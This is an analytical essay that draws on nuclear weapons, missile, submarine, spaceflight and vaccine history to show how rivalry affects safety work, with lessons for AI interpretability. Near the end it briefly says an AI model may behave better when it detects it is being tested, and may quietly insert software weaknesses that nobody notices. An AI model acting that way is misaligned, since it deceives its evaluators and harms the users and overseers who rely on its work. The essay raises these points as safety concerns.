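Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent for talks between rivals about a dangerous technology. Their history also shows, through documents that are now public, how much American scientists understood about the weapons when the government, under pressure from a rival, tested them or put them into service.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942, some of the physicists planning the American atomic bomb worried that it might burn up the whole atmosphere. One of them, Edward Teller, had calculated that the explosion could be hot enough to make nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and cause more fusion. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, went to Michigan to warn his superior, Arthur Compton.

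Compton later told the novelist Pearl Buck how he had reacted. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. He thought a disaster would be much worse than a rival's victory, and in most of the race models, caution is beneficial under that condition.

Hans Bethe, who later headed the project's theoretical division, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he said in 1982 that he hadn't believed in the danger "from the first minute". Bethe estimated that the first bomb's temperature and pressure would be too low to ignite the atmosphere. But nobody had measured how readily the relevant nuclei fuse, as Physics Today points out, so the physicists couldn't rule out ignition. At the first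 test, Trinity, in New Mexico in July 1945, the flash lasted longer than James Conant, one of the project's leaders, had expected, and for a moment he thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

A year after the test, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote a fuller argument in a secret report. They compared the energy that nitrogen reactions would add to a mass of hot air with the energy its electrons would lose as radiation. Where they lacked data, they assumed the worst, for instance that two nitrogen nuclei would react every time they touched, and they still found that the losses exceeded the gains.

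The margin shrank as the air got hotter, to a factor of only about 1.6 at the most worrying temperature. But a bomb would have had to split every atom in more than a thousand tonnes of fissile material to heat even a ball of air 60 metres in radius to that temperature. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. The report still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

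So a race with Nazi Germany did not stop the physicists from checking. But the check took only some of a few theorists' time and delayed nothing else, and they would have died with everyone else if they had been wrong. Nobody had to choose between a safe answer and a year's delay, so Compton's willingness to lose the war was never tested, and he was recalling it 17 years later. The project's pace doesn't suggest that its leaders would have found such a delay easy. Germany surrendered two months before the Trinity test, and Oppenheimer later testified that his laboratory never worked harder for speed than in the period after the surrender. By then President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and wanted to know whether the bomb worked.

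### Castle Bravo

Nine years later, physicists in the same weapons programme made a serious mistake about fusion. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to heat and compress a second fuel until its nuclei fuse. The United States had tested a full-scale device in November 1952, but it was far too big for an aircraft and ran on liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that had to be kept extremely cold. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a smaller device with a solid fuel, lithium deuteride. American designers were already working on solid-fuelled bombs, and they tested one, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954.

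They expected an explosion equivalent to about 6 million tonnes of TNT (6 megatons). It came to 15.

The lithium in the bomb was about 40% lithium-6 and 60% lithium-7. A neutron that hits lithium-6 produces tritium, which fuses easily with deuterium, another heavy form of hydrogen. A fast enough neutron also splits lithium-7, producing tritium and a neutron, but the designers had treated lithium-7 as almost inert. The bomb therefore had much more usable fuel than they had expected, and the additional fusion produced more neutrons to split the uranium around it.

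Radioactive ash fell on the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utirik and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September. The US Navy did not evacuate the islanders until two to three days after the explosion.

The Americans continued the test series anyway. On 27 March, less than four weeks after Bravo, they exploded a bomb called Romeo, whose lithium was mostly lithium-7. They had first predicted a yield of 4 megatons and raised the estimate after Bravo, but the actual yield was 11. In April, a bomb called Koon produced about a tenth of its predicted yield. The organisers enlarged the area that ships had to avoid, but pressure from outside the programme led to larger changes. Fallout from Bravo set off protests around the world, which helped bring about a pause in testing in 1958 and a 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere.

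Although rivalry clearly set the timetable, a slower programme might still have made the same mistake. Physicists could have measured the lithium-7 reaction in a laboratory, but they would first have had to suspect that it mattered, and more time would not have guaranteed that.

The two calculations handled uncertainty in opposite ways. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller didn't know how often nitrogen nuclei would react, so they used the highest plausible figure. Bravo's designers were also uncertain about a reaction, but in effect they set its rate near zero. The philosopher Toby Ord observes in *The Precipice* (2020) that the weapons physicists got one of their two major thermonuclear calculations right and the other wrong. He concludes that such a record is too poor to justify risking the world on a calculation, not that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was one in two.

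### The W47 warhead

Bravo exploded with too much force. The W47, the warhead of the first American submarine missile, might well not have exploded at all.

At a Navy study in 1956, Teller promised a warhead small enough for a compact new missile, soon named Polaris. According to *UGM-27 Polaris*, the Navy cared little whether the warhead yielded half a megaton or a whole one, as long as it fitted the missile and was ready by the deadline. A participant writing for the Naval Submarine League recalls that three months' work produced a completely new concept, with the payload cut from 3,500 pounds to less than 850. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the Navy brought the deadline forward by several years, to 1960.

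Teller's colleagues at the Livermore laboratory in California got the warhead down to about 600 pounds, less than half the weight of most others at the time. They did this partly by setting off the conventional explosive around the core at only two points. The explosive squeezes the core until a nuclear chain reaction starts, so designers have to make sure this won't happen if a fire or a stray bullet sets off the explosive at one point. A warhead that meets this requirement is "one-point safe". American designers came to accept a nuclear yield equivalent to at most four pounds of explosive.

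*NWAS Polaris Part 3*, an article on the hobbyist history site Naval Gazing, describes a one-point test of the W47 warhead that produced a yield of 100 tons, roughly 50,000 times the safety limit. The test took place just before the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in late 1958, so Livermore had to find a fix without being able to try it in a nuclear explosion.

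The laboratory put a wire of neutron-absorbing metal inside the warhead's hollow core. With the wire in place, an accident could not start a chain reaction. A small motor would pull the wire out when the missile armed the warhead. The submarine *George Washington* left on the first Polaris patrol in November 1960 carrying 16 of these missiles.

The wire tended to become brittle in storage. It could then snap or jam as the motor pulled it out, and any wire left in the core would stop the warhead from working. Estimates of the share of warheads that would have failed range from half to three-quarters. At the upper estimate, if a submarine had fired all 16 of its missiles, an average of four would have produced nuclear explosions. Livermore had to rebuild the warheads, which took until well into the 1960s.

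In May 1962 the submarine *Ethan Allen* fired a Polaris missile with a live warhead over the Pacific, and the warhead exploded as intended. This test told the Navy little about how reliable its other Polaris warheads were, because a single shot would succeed half the time even if half of the warheads were faulty.

The W47 warhead doesn't fit easily with the race models' finding that rivalry weakens precautions least when a failure mainly harms whoever causes it. A dud would have harmed only the United States, yet it deployed the W47 before testing the safety device in a nuclear explosion. But the Navy, unlike the teams in the models, didn't know how likely its system was to fail. It may also have been willing to accept a doubtful warhead because Soviet leaders couldn't know which missiles would fail, and even four explosions would have been a powerful deterrent.

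It is hard to say how much the race was to blame for this. A later deadline would have given Livermore time to find a better design. But the moratorium, an act of restraint between rivals, also prevented the laboratory from testing the remedy.

Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, emphasize the moratorium. They report that a third of the warhead designs that entered the American stockpile after 1958 needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems, and that testing revealed the problem in three-quarters of those cases. For the W47, they list corroding fissile material and vulnerability to anti-missile defences as well as one-point safety. In every case, they write, experts had thought the weapon was reliable and adequately tested when it entered service.

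All three worked at Livermore and were arguing against further limits on testing. *No Serious Problems*, from the Los Alamos Study Group, a critic of the weapons laboratories, blames serious past failures on design changes that the laboratories made without proof-testing, and concludes that they should stop making such changes. The W47's wire fits both accounts, since Livermore changed the design and could not check the result.

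During the same moratorium, a safety concern did delay deployment. After re-analysing earlier tests, scientists realised that a new hydrogen bomb, the B28, might not be one-point safe. Miller and colleagues say that the government drastically slowed production and put some bomber missions in Europe on hold "at a time of high international tension". The delay ended when the laboratory switched to a safer design for which it already had test data. Officials held a weapon back during an intense rivalry when they had specific evidence of a fault that could kill their own people and an available fix.

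### A lock that commanders did not want

In the 1950s, the United States stationed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, some of them on allied aircraft, to offset the Soviet Union's larger armies. The law required the weapons to stay in American custody, but sometimes the only American guarding them was a young sentry beside a German fighter-bomber. Members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy saw this in late 1960 and were appalled. After reading the committee's report, President Kennedy halted the spread of the weapons to allied forces.

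Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, proposed an electromechanical lock that would keep a weapon from working until someone entered a code. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) dates the start of these locks, then called "prescribed action links", to 1960. The name soon became "permissive action link", or PAL, which sounded less restrictive to the officers who would have to use it. The original motive was to keep American control over weapons held by allies, according to the computer scientist Bellovin (2004). The locks also guard against terrorists, enemy troops and rogue American crews.

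The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected to the locks. They argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they cared more about readiness. A lock might jam, or the code might not arrive in time if a Soviet attack had destroyed the headquarters that held it. Some officers also took the locks as an insult. In Britain, the Royal Navy told the government that it would be invidious to suggest that its officers might defy orders, according to a 2007 BBC *Newsnight* report. *Newsnight* also reported that the Royal Air Force armed its last nuclear bombs with a key like the one for a bicycle lock until it retired them in 1998.

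Kennedy overruled the Joint Chiefs, and the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), dated 6 June, committed the government to buying the locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether American or allied troops would fire it. The US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the project top priority the following March.

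The locks went first to the weapons that might fall into an ally's hands, and took ten years or more to reach many of those that only Americans controlled. *Permissive link for Minuteman* (US Department of Defense, 1963) records that in August 1963 officials put off deciding whether to fit the locks to the long-range Minuteman missile until they had a feasibility study. The Air Force's bombers got them in the 1970s. The Navy did not fit them to its submarine missiles at any point in the Cold War, arguing that a submerged submarine might be unable to receive a code and that no terrorist was likely to board one.

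Installing a lock may do little if the people who operate it don't want it. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that the Air Force set its missiles' launch codes to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. The Air Force denies that it ever used such a code. If Blair was right, his commanders installed the locks as ordered but made them ineffective.

Rivalry both encouraged and hindered the use of locks on nuclear weapons. It created the danger by spreading weapons across Europe, and it gave commanders their reason to resist the locks. But Kennedy needed the locks to compete, because they let him resume the deployments he had halted. In this way, the locks resemble the interpretability tools that developers are most willing to pay for, which make a system usable where it otherwise wouldn't be.

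### When rivals share a safeguard

A rival's unguarded nuclear weapon is dangerous to everyone, so the United States had some reason to want the Soviet Union to put locks on its weapons too. In December 1962, John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the American locks in a public speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) why governments share nuclear safety and security technology in some cases and withhold it in others. He compares four decisions about American help to the Soviet Union in the early 1960s and to Russia, China and Pakistan from the 1990s onwards. His evidence includes government documents and interviews with people who worked on nuclear security.

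His explanation is based on the complexity of the safeguard. The first locks were simple, so once Soviet engineers knew that a weapon could have a coded lock and why that was useful, they could design their own. McNaughton had told them nothing about how to build a better bomb. Later locks sit deep inside the warhead, where they are meant to be very hard to bypass. A general description of such a lock isn't much use, because an engineer has to know how it fits around the explosive and the electronics of a particular warhead. Much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by working together rather than by reading.

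Sharing a complex safeguard is risky for both sides. The country that gives help may reveal how its own warheads work. The country that receives it has to expose its designs to foreign experts, who could learn how to disable its weapons or leave a flaw in the safeguard. Ding argues that governments will accept those risks only if their scientists already trust each other.

American and Russian weapons scientists began visiting each other's laboratories as the Soviet Union collapsed, and by the mid-1990s they were working together on the safety and security of warheads. Chinese scientists asked in the 1990s about the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, but American officials feared giving away too much about warhead design and refused. Contacts between American and Chinese laboratories had barely begun when accusations of Chinese nuclear spying ended them in the late 1990s.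 Pakistan received money, training and equipment for guarding its weapons after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States did not give it the advanced locks, and Pakistani officials were reluctant to let Americans near their warheads.

Four cases with the same donor can't separate complexity from politics. Russia in the 1990s was poor, fairly friendly and in need of help, while the spying scandal would probably have ended cooperation with China even on a simple device. Ding's account is still useful because hostility alone doesn't explain the record. The United States publicised the first locks two months after the Cuban missile crisis, when relations with Moscow were far worse than its relations with Beijing in the 1990s. (The distinction matches the one between publishing an interpretability method and running it on a rival's secret model.)

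### How far the comparison holds

One objection to using warheads as a guide to AI is that physicists design a warhead from known laws, whereas nobody designs the internal workings of a trained network. This objection is strongest for the ignition calculation. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could rule out a disaster without knowing every detail because the laws of physics limited the energy the reactions could produce. Interpretability has no comparable law. Assuming the worst about each unexamined part of a network gives no upper bound on the harm the network might do, because the worst case is that the part does something harmful.

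The gap between how well people understand ordinary warheads and neural networks is smaller than it seems. Miller and colleagues call nuclear weapon design "largely an empirical science". Designers usually tested a weapon fewer than ten times over its life and relied on experienced judgement for the rest. Two warheads from later decades, the W68 and W84, had lower yields than their designers predicted, and the laboratory still couldn't explain why after studying the results. Weapon designers chose every component and knew the equations, yet they could be wrong about a weapon for years. AI developers know much less about how a network works, so they shouldn't put great trust in a record of good tests.

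AI developers do have an advantage, because their systems get much more use. Warheads sit unused in submarines, while millions of people use a popular AI model every day, so a fault as common as the W47's would show up within hours. Faults that appear only under rare conditions could still stay hidden as long as the W47's did. A company can also withdraw a faulty model much faster than Livermore could rebuild its warheads, unless the company has published the weights.

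Governments also owned every nuclear warhead, so a president could order a lock and pay for it, and no customer would switch to a cheaper weapon without one. An AI company that adds a safeguard its customers dislike may lose them to a domestic competitor. On the other hand, customers, courts and journalists can put pressure on a company, whereas Kennedy's order to install the locks was secret. The locks are also an imperfect analogy for interpretability because they control who can use a weapon without showing how it works. They are closer to the access controls that AI companies put on models with dangerous hacking skills.

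The nuclear record supports the claim that rivalry leads governments to fund research. When the Soviet Union agreed to the 1963 treaty, Kennedy promised to maintain modern weapons laboratories and an aggressive programme of underground tests, and the tests exposed faults that the laboratories then corrected. But scientists often understood a weapon only after it had entered the stockpile. The United States had 24 designs in its stockpile in 1961, and after testing resumed, scientists realised that four had problems that only further nuclear tests could resolve.

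A safeguard added in a hurry needs as much testing as the system it protects. The safety wire in the W47 warhead made the weapon safer but also unreliable. Developers who train a model to behave better shortly before its release, or suppress one of its internal patterns, similarly risk changing something they haven't measured.

Whether nuclear weapons got locks depended on who decided. The officers responsible for readiness opposed them, and the weapons in Europe got them because Congress investigated and a president with authority over those officers insisted. Where nobody insisted, as with the Navy's submarines, the weapons went without locks. Hegseth's 2026 memo leaves much of the comparable decision about AI to the people responsible for deploying it quickly.

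## Evidence from missiles, submarines, spaceflight and vaccines

The US Navy never put coded locks on its submarine missiles during the Cold War. But in 1963, after a submarine sank with everyone on board, it began requiring written proof that a new submarine's hull and pipes could withstand the pressure before letting it dive to full depth. If governments demand understanding mainly after accidents, a race in AI may produce interpretable systems only after serious harm. Early missiles, the Moon race and the Covid-19 vaccines offer further evidence. Several competing vaccine makers promised to wait for proof even though none of their vaccines had yet hurt the public.

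### Atlas missiles and system safety

In 1954, a committee of scientists advised the US Air Force to speed up work on Atlas, its first intercontinental missile, because the Soviet Union seemed to be developing both hydrogen bombs and missiles to carry them. Engineers normally finished testing a weapon before producing and deploying it. The Air Force did all three at once, on a scale no earlier military programme had tried, according to U.S. Space Force's *1st Generation Air Force Ballistic Missiles*.

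MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson describes the Air Force's reasoning in *Safety III* (2020). The Air Force knew that building silos for missiles it was still testing would lead to expensive changes later, but it thought the time saved was worth the money if the alternative was nuclear war. It had plenty of warnings. Just six months before the Atlas missile was due to enter service, the fifth in a row exploded at Cape Canaveral (Air & Space Forces Magazine).

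A later model, the Atlas F, stood in an underground silo with kerosene on board. Its crew added liquid oxygen, at −183°C, only when preparing to launch. Crews practised by removing the warhead, loading the oxygen, raising the missile to the surface, lowering it and draining the oxygen. Between June 1963 and May 1964, four missiles blew up during these exercises and destroyed their silos. Nobody was hurt, according to the missile veteran Charlie Simpson (2006), whose *LOX and RP-1* draws on a Senate investigation.

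Two of the explosions followed decisions that must have looked cautious. In February 1964, after a liquid spill in a silo in New Mexico, the squadron commander cut power to equipment classed as non-essential, including the main exhaust fan, the pump for the fire sprays and the pumps that cooled the diesel generators. A generator overheated and ignited fuel vapour, and the fire burned wires that controlled an oxygen valve. The valve opened and the silo exploded. A month later, another crew kept a pressure valve shut because the silo already had too much oxygen in it. Pressure built up until the valve opened by itself and sprayed liquid oxygen on the steel cables holding the launch platform. The cables snapped in the cold, and the loaded missile dropped about three feet and exploded.

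Investigators blamed errors of judgement in both cases, and design faults in the first. But to judge correctly, the crews would have needed to know how pumps, valves, fumes and cables affected one another, and nobody had been responsible for working that out. Each designer looked after one component, so problems between components went unnoticed.

Engineers developed the discipline of system safety to find such problems. In *An Introduction to System Safety*, Leveson (2013) distinguishes it from reliability, which concerns whether each part does what its specification requires. A system can fail even when every part works as specified. Engineers therefore begin with a disaster, such as a fire in the silo, and work backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. They do this early because most decisions that affect safety come before the detailed design. One of their first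 tools was the fault tree, a diagram of these combinations of events. A fault tree for a silo fire would show that fuel vapour is dangerous only if something can ignite it, which would lead an engineer to ask what might make the generators overheat.

Missile accidents did a lot to spread system safety, but they did not create it. The aviation engineer C. O. Miller may have coined the term in 1954. The Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, about ten a week, and blamed most of its accidents on pilots. It could not do the same for missiles, which had no pilots. It issued its first system safety requirements for missiles in 1962, before any Atlas F had exploded in its silo, and Minuteman became the first weapon with a formal system safety programme. In August 1965, a fire in a Titan II silo in Arkansas killed 53 workers who were modifying it. The next year, the Defense Department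 required system safety on all its development contracts.

Leveson says that the Atlas F needed such expensive repairs that the Air Force retired it early and brought Minuteman forward. Safety was probably not the only reason. Minuteman burned solid fuel and could launch in about a minute, whereas loading an Atlas F with oxygen took up to ten minutes. A week before the first Atlas F explosion, the Air Force had also approved plans to retire earlier Atlas models. Minuteman was both the safer missile and the better weapon, so in this case the arms race gave the Air Force a reason to prefer the safer missile.

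### The *Thresher* and the submarines that followed

The USS *Thresher*, the first of a new class of nuclear submarines, had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints that had to withstand the full pressure of the sea. During its last stay in a shipyard, inspectors checked 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the understanding that this would not delay the vessel. They found 14% substandard. Leveson (2011) points out in *Engineering a Safer World* that if the rest were no better, more than 400 joints were substandard. The Navy sent the submarine to sea anyway. On 10 April 1963 it sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people on board.

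A court of inquiry concluded that a joint had failed and that the flooding had shorted out electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. When the crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks, moisture froze in the air system and blocked it. Some later analysts think an electrical failure came first. Either way, the Navy had a tool for inspecting the inside of the joints and had got a worrying result from it, but still sent the submarine to sea. AI companies are in a similar position when they inspect a model before release without having decided what finding would stop the release.

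The Navy kept its other submarines in service. It restricted how deep they could go until it understood the loss, according to NAVSEA, the command that oversees the building and repair of its ships. Fifty-four days after the sinking, the Navy set up a certification programme called SUBSAFE, and it issued the detailed requirements that December.

SUBSAFE covers only a submarine's ability to keep water out and to recover if water gets in. It requires verifiable measurements or tests showing that each critical part meets its requirements. A part without that evidence fails, however good the work on it was. Estimates of the probability of an accident don't count, because people usually can't check them.

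The Navy also divided decision-making authority. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule but can choose only from designs that an independent technical authority has approved. A separate safety office checks the work of both. When managers complain that the requirements will make a submarine late, the Navy still enforces them. Authority over nuclear locks on submarines was not divided in this way, and the officers responsible for readiness prevailed.

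The U.S. Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years, and 454 people died, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. It has not lost a submarine certified under its SUBSAFE safety programme since. That comparison slightly overstates the programme's effect, because submarines were already becoming safer. Only three of the 16 losses came after the Second World War, about one every six years. Even at that rate, the Navy would have expected to lose about ten more by now.

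The Navy has lost one submarine since SUBSAFE began, the USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Navy had deferred its SUBSAFE inspections and shortened its overhaul, partly because Cold War pressures made it reluctant to keep submarines out of service. So the rivalry eroded the new standard within five years. Those decisions may not have caused the sinking, however. Leveson thinks one of the submarine's own torpedoes probably exploded, and SUBSAFE doesn't cover weapons. NAVSEA lists the cause as unknown.

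The Soviet Navy took part in the same arms race and lost more nuclear submarines than the US Navy. K-8 sank in 1970, K-219 in 1986 and *Komsomolets* in 1989. K-429 sank in 1983 but was salvaged and returned to service. Russia lost the *Kursk* and its crew of 118 in 2000. Rivalry alone therefore doesn't determine how safe a country's submarines are. But the comparison is a poor test of SUBSAFE, because most of these losses began with fires or exploding weapons, which the US Navy handles under other programmes.

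### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

President Kennedy had promised to land an American on the Moon before 1970. By January 1967, NASA was planning its first crewed Apollo flight for the following month. On 27 January, a fire in the cabin killed three astronauts while they were rehearsing the countdown on the launch pad. The cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly more than atmospheric pressure.

NASA's engineers knew that materials burn fiercely in oxygen. Four months before the Apollo 1 fire, Hilliard Paige, an executive at General Electric, had warned the manager of the spacecraft programme that the first fire in a spacecraft might well be fatal. The crew had also complained about flammable material in the cabin. But Mercury and Gemini, the two previous American spacecraft, had flown safely with pure oxygen, and the rocket under Apollo 1 held no fuel during the test. The official review board found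 that those responsible for the test had "failed to identify it as being hazardous", as quoted in Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*. According to a Senate committee report excerpted by NASA, the only explanation officials offered was that they believed they had removed everything that could start a fire.

The board never identified the spark, but it could still recommend changes because it knew what had made the fire deadly, including the pressurised oxygen, the flammable materials and a hatch that the crew could not open in time. NASA changed the cabin atmosphere at launch to a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen, replaced much of the flammable material and fitted a hatch that opened in seconds. Engineers can sometimes make a system safer without knowing exactly how it failed, as long as they understand what limits the damage. An AI developer might similarly restrict what a model can access instead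 of learning why it misbehaves, though this assumes that the restrictions hold.

NASA also borrowed from the missile programmes. It brought in General Electric to help write safety procedures and hired Jerome Lederer, whose seminars had helped establish system safety, to run its own large safety programme. Apollo 7 carried the next crew in October 1968, 20 months after the fire. NASA tested the Moon rocket without astronauts during the halt in crewed flights, and it still won the race by landing on the Moon in July 1969.

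The Soviet Union launched Soyuz 1 less than three months after the Apollo fire. It had not sent anyone into space for two years, and its leaders wanted a spectacular flight in which two crewed spacecraft would dock. All three earlier attempts to fly the new Soyuz spacecraft without a crew had gone badly. One spacecraft destroyed itself on the way home, one caught fire on the launch pad, and one burned a hole in its heat shield and sank through the ice of the Aral Sea. (A well-known story that engineers had listed 203 faults before the crewed flight comes from a much later and disputed account.)

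Vladimir Komarov took off alone on 23 April 1967. A solar panel failed to open, and controllers ordered him home and cancelled the launch of a second spacecraft, which was to carry three men. His main parachute stuck in its container, the reserve tangled, and he died when the capsule hit the ground. The known problems were good reasons not to fly, but the earlier flights had not revealed the fault that killed him. The second spacecraft would probably have had the same fault. The Soviet Union flew only uncrewed spacecraft until October 1968, when it launched its next cosmonaut, 18 months after the accident.

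Both governments stopped crewed flights for a year and a half or more at the height of the race, without any agreement between them, because each had just lost a crew in a spacecraft accident and another death would have been a propaganda defeat. Each stopped only after its own crew had died, and one side's accident didn't make the other more careful.

Secrecy had already kept one safety lesson from spreading. In March 1961, a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died after a fire in an oxygen-rich chamber on the ground. The Soviet Union concealed the accident until 1986. NASA might not have acted on the news, since American researchers had had oxygen fires of their own, but a death would have been harder to ignore than those fires.

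### Sputnik V and the vaccine makers' pledge

On 11 August 2020, Russia became the first country to approve a Covid-19 vaccine for general use. It named the vaccine Sputnik V, after the satellite with which the Soviet Union had beaten the United States into space. Only 76 volunteers took part in the trials. Even if none of them had a serious reaction, the true rate of such reactions could be as high as about 4% (the upper 95% confidence limit). The trials measured immune responses but could not show whether the vaccine prevented illness. An association of companies that run clinical trials in Russia asked the government to wait for a large trial, but it refused.

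The vaccine's developers announced the first results of that trial in November 2020, three months after the approval. A peer-reviewed analysis in February 2021 put the vaccine's effectiveness at 91.6%, although outside scientists questioned some of the data. No one has shown that the early approval caused large-scale harm. Russia gained little from approving the vaccine early, because it began mass vaccination in December 2020, the same week as Britain. Many Russians declined the vaccine, but they had distrusted their health authorities long before the approval.

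China also began using vaccines before the large trials had finished. It allowed its armed forces to use one in June 2020 and began giving others to selected workers that summer.

Western companies were racing too, and President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November. On 8 September, nine companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, pledged not to apply for approval until a large trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. On 9 November, Pfizer announced the first results from its trial of more than 43,000 participants. Britain approved the vaccine on 2 December and the United States on 11 December.

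The pledge was fairly easy to keep because the US regulator already intended to require this evidence. It had said in June that a vaccine should be at least 50% effective, and in October, after the White House had delayed the guidance, it asked for a median of two months' safety data. A company that applied early would probably have gained nothing. Each company also needed public trust, and a scandal at one could have frightened people away from every company's vaccine.

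Waiting also cost the companies less than it might have. The US government paid several of them to manufacture doses while the trials were still running. Like the Atlas programme, the vaccine programme overlapped production with testing, and it risked throwing away a lot of finished product. Unlike the Air Force, it didn't put the product into service until the tests were complete. (The wait still had a human cost, since the vaccines worked and thousands of people were dying of Covid-19 every day.)

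These conditions are mostly missing for interpretability. No regulator has a test of whether a model is understood that is as clear as counting infections in two groups, and nobody can say how long researchers would need to pass one. The vaccine makers also waited for evidence of what their products did, not for a full explanation of how they worked. That was reasonable because a vaccine works the same way during a trial as afterwards, whereas an AI model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

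### What rivalry paid for

The table compares the cases. Its last column gives the time until the next crewed flight for the two spacecraft, and the time from Sputnik V's approval to the first announced results of its large trial.

| Case | Rivalry | Not understood at deployment | Harm | Safety work | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas F | Very strong, military | How missile and silo equipment affected one another | Four missiles and silos destroyed | System safety on all defence development contracts | About 3 years after the first silo explosion |
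| *Thresher* | Very strong, military | How many pipe joints were bad | 129 deaths | SUBSAFE | 54 days |
| Apollo 1 | Very strong, prestige | How dangerous the cabin was in a ground test | 3 deaths | New cabin atmosphere, materials and hatch | 20 months |
| Soyuz 1 | Very strong, prestige | Whether the parachute would come out | 1 death | Redesigned parachute system, uncrewed flights | 18 months |
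| Sputnik V | Strong, prestige and influence | Whether it prevented illness, and its rarer side effects | No large harm shown | Large trial | 3 months |

Rivalry created the budgets for the missiles, submarines and spacecraft, including the money for making them safer. It also gave governments a reason to repair them rather than abandon them. But the rivalry was just as intense before the accidents, when the same organisations tolerated bad pipe joints and an oxygen-filled cabin. The accidents changed how much of the money went to safety and who could stop a launch or a dive. The American AI companies' pauses in 2026 mostly followed the same pattern, since they came after incidents.

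The best counterexample is a later submarine programme. When the US Navy began to steer submarines electronically, its engineers noticed that aircraft with similar controls carried similar risks, and they started a safety programme before anything had gone wrong. The vaccine makers' restraint also had older origins. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, the United States began requiring proof that medicines work. Safety work on a new technology can therefore begin before its first accident if people take an earlier accident elsewhere seriously enough.

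### Limits of the comparison

Historians have written far more about the *Thresher* than about submarines that entered service on a tight schedule and worked, so a list of famous failures makes haste look more dangerous than it was. To estimate the danger, researchers would need to compare all rushed projects with similar projects that had more time.

None of the cases shows what would have happened without rivalry. The submarine record allows a partial comparison, and it doesn't support the simple argument that rivalry makes accidents more common. Between 1920 and 1941, before the Cold War, the US Navy lost seven submarines to accidents, or about one every three years. From 1945 until the *Thresher* sank in 1963, at the height of the rivalry with the Soviet Union, it lost one every six years. Better technology probably explains much of the improvement, but Cold War spending paid for some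 of that technology.

Companies also release unsafe products when no enemy is involved. The British manufacturer de Havilland put the first jet airliner, the Comet, into service in 1952, years ahead of its American competitors. De Havilland was competing mainly for airline orders, though national pride played a part. In January 1954, a Comet broke up over the Mediterranean. The airline BOAC grounded the others, modified them to address the causes engineers thought most likely, and resumed flights in March. Two weeks later a second Comet broke up, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 56.

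Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure until the cabin split. The metal had cracked from repeated stress. De Havilland had tested thoroughly for this, but the result was misleading because the test section had earlier been put under unusually high pressure, which accidentally made the metal more resistant to cracking. An AI company that fixes a model's bad behaviour without finding the cause is doing what BOAC did in March 1954, when it resumed Comet flights after modifying the aircraft without knowing why one had crashed.

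### When accidents teach too little or too late

Early aircraft designers used a method engineers call "fly-fix-fly", in which they flew an aircraft until something went wrong, repaired the fault and flew it again. O'Reilly's *The History of System Safety* notes that this worked best with low, slow aircraft and was unacceptable for systems that had to be safe the first time, such as nuclear weapons. Suppose a fault causes one failure in every thousand uses. Under fly-fix-fly, the operator learns about the fault only after the first failure, which could wreck a silo or destroy a city. If that failure ended the whole enterprise, nobody would be left to fix the fault.

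Faster development makes this worse. Leveson observes that companies used to take about thirty years to turn a discovery into a product but by 2011 took two or three, which leaves little time to gain experience with one design before the next replaces it. By the time investigators understand an AI model, it may already be out of date. Millions of people may also use copies of the same model, so a fault can appear everywhere at once. By contrast, when the *Thresher* sank, the Navy could keep every other submarine in shallower water while it looked for the cause.

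Learning from accidents also depends on noticing them. In April 2021, American regulators paused the use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine after six reports of a rare and dangerous kind of blood clot among about 6.8 million doses, or roughly one in 1.1 million. At that rate, a trial that gave the vaccine to 20,000 people would have had only about a 2% chance of including a case. Regulators found the problem because doctors recognised an unusual illness and reported it through a system designed for that purpose.

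A model that quietly inserted weaknesses into software might leave nothing that a user would recognise as an accident. Anyone who found one of the weaknesses could mistake it for an ordinary programming error. Without records of what the model had done and tools for tracing why, investigators might not know that an accident had happened, so accidents can't substitute for interpretability research in such cases.
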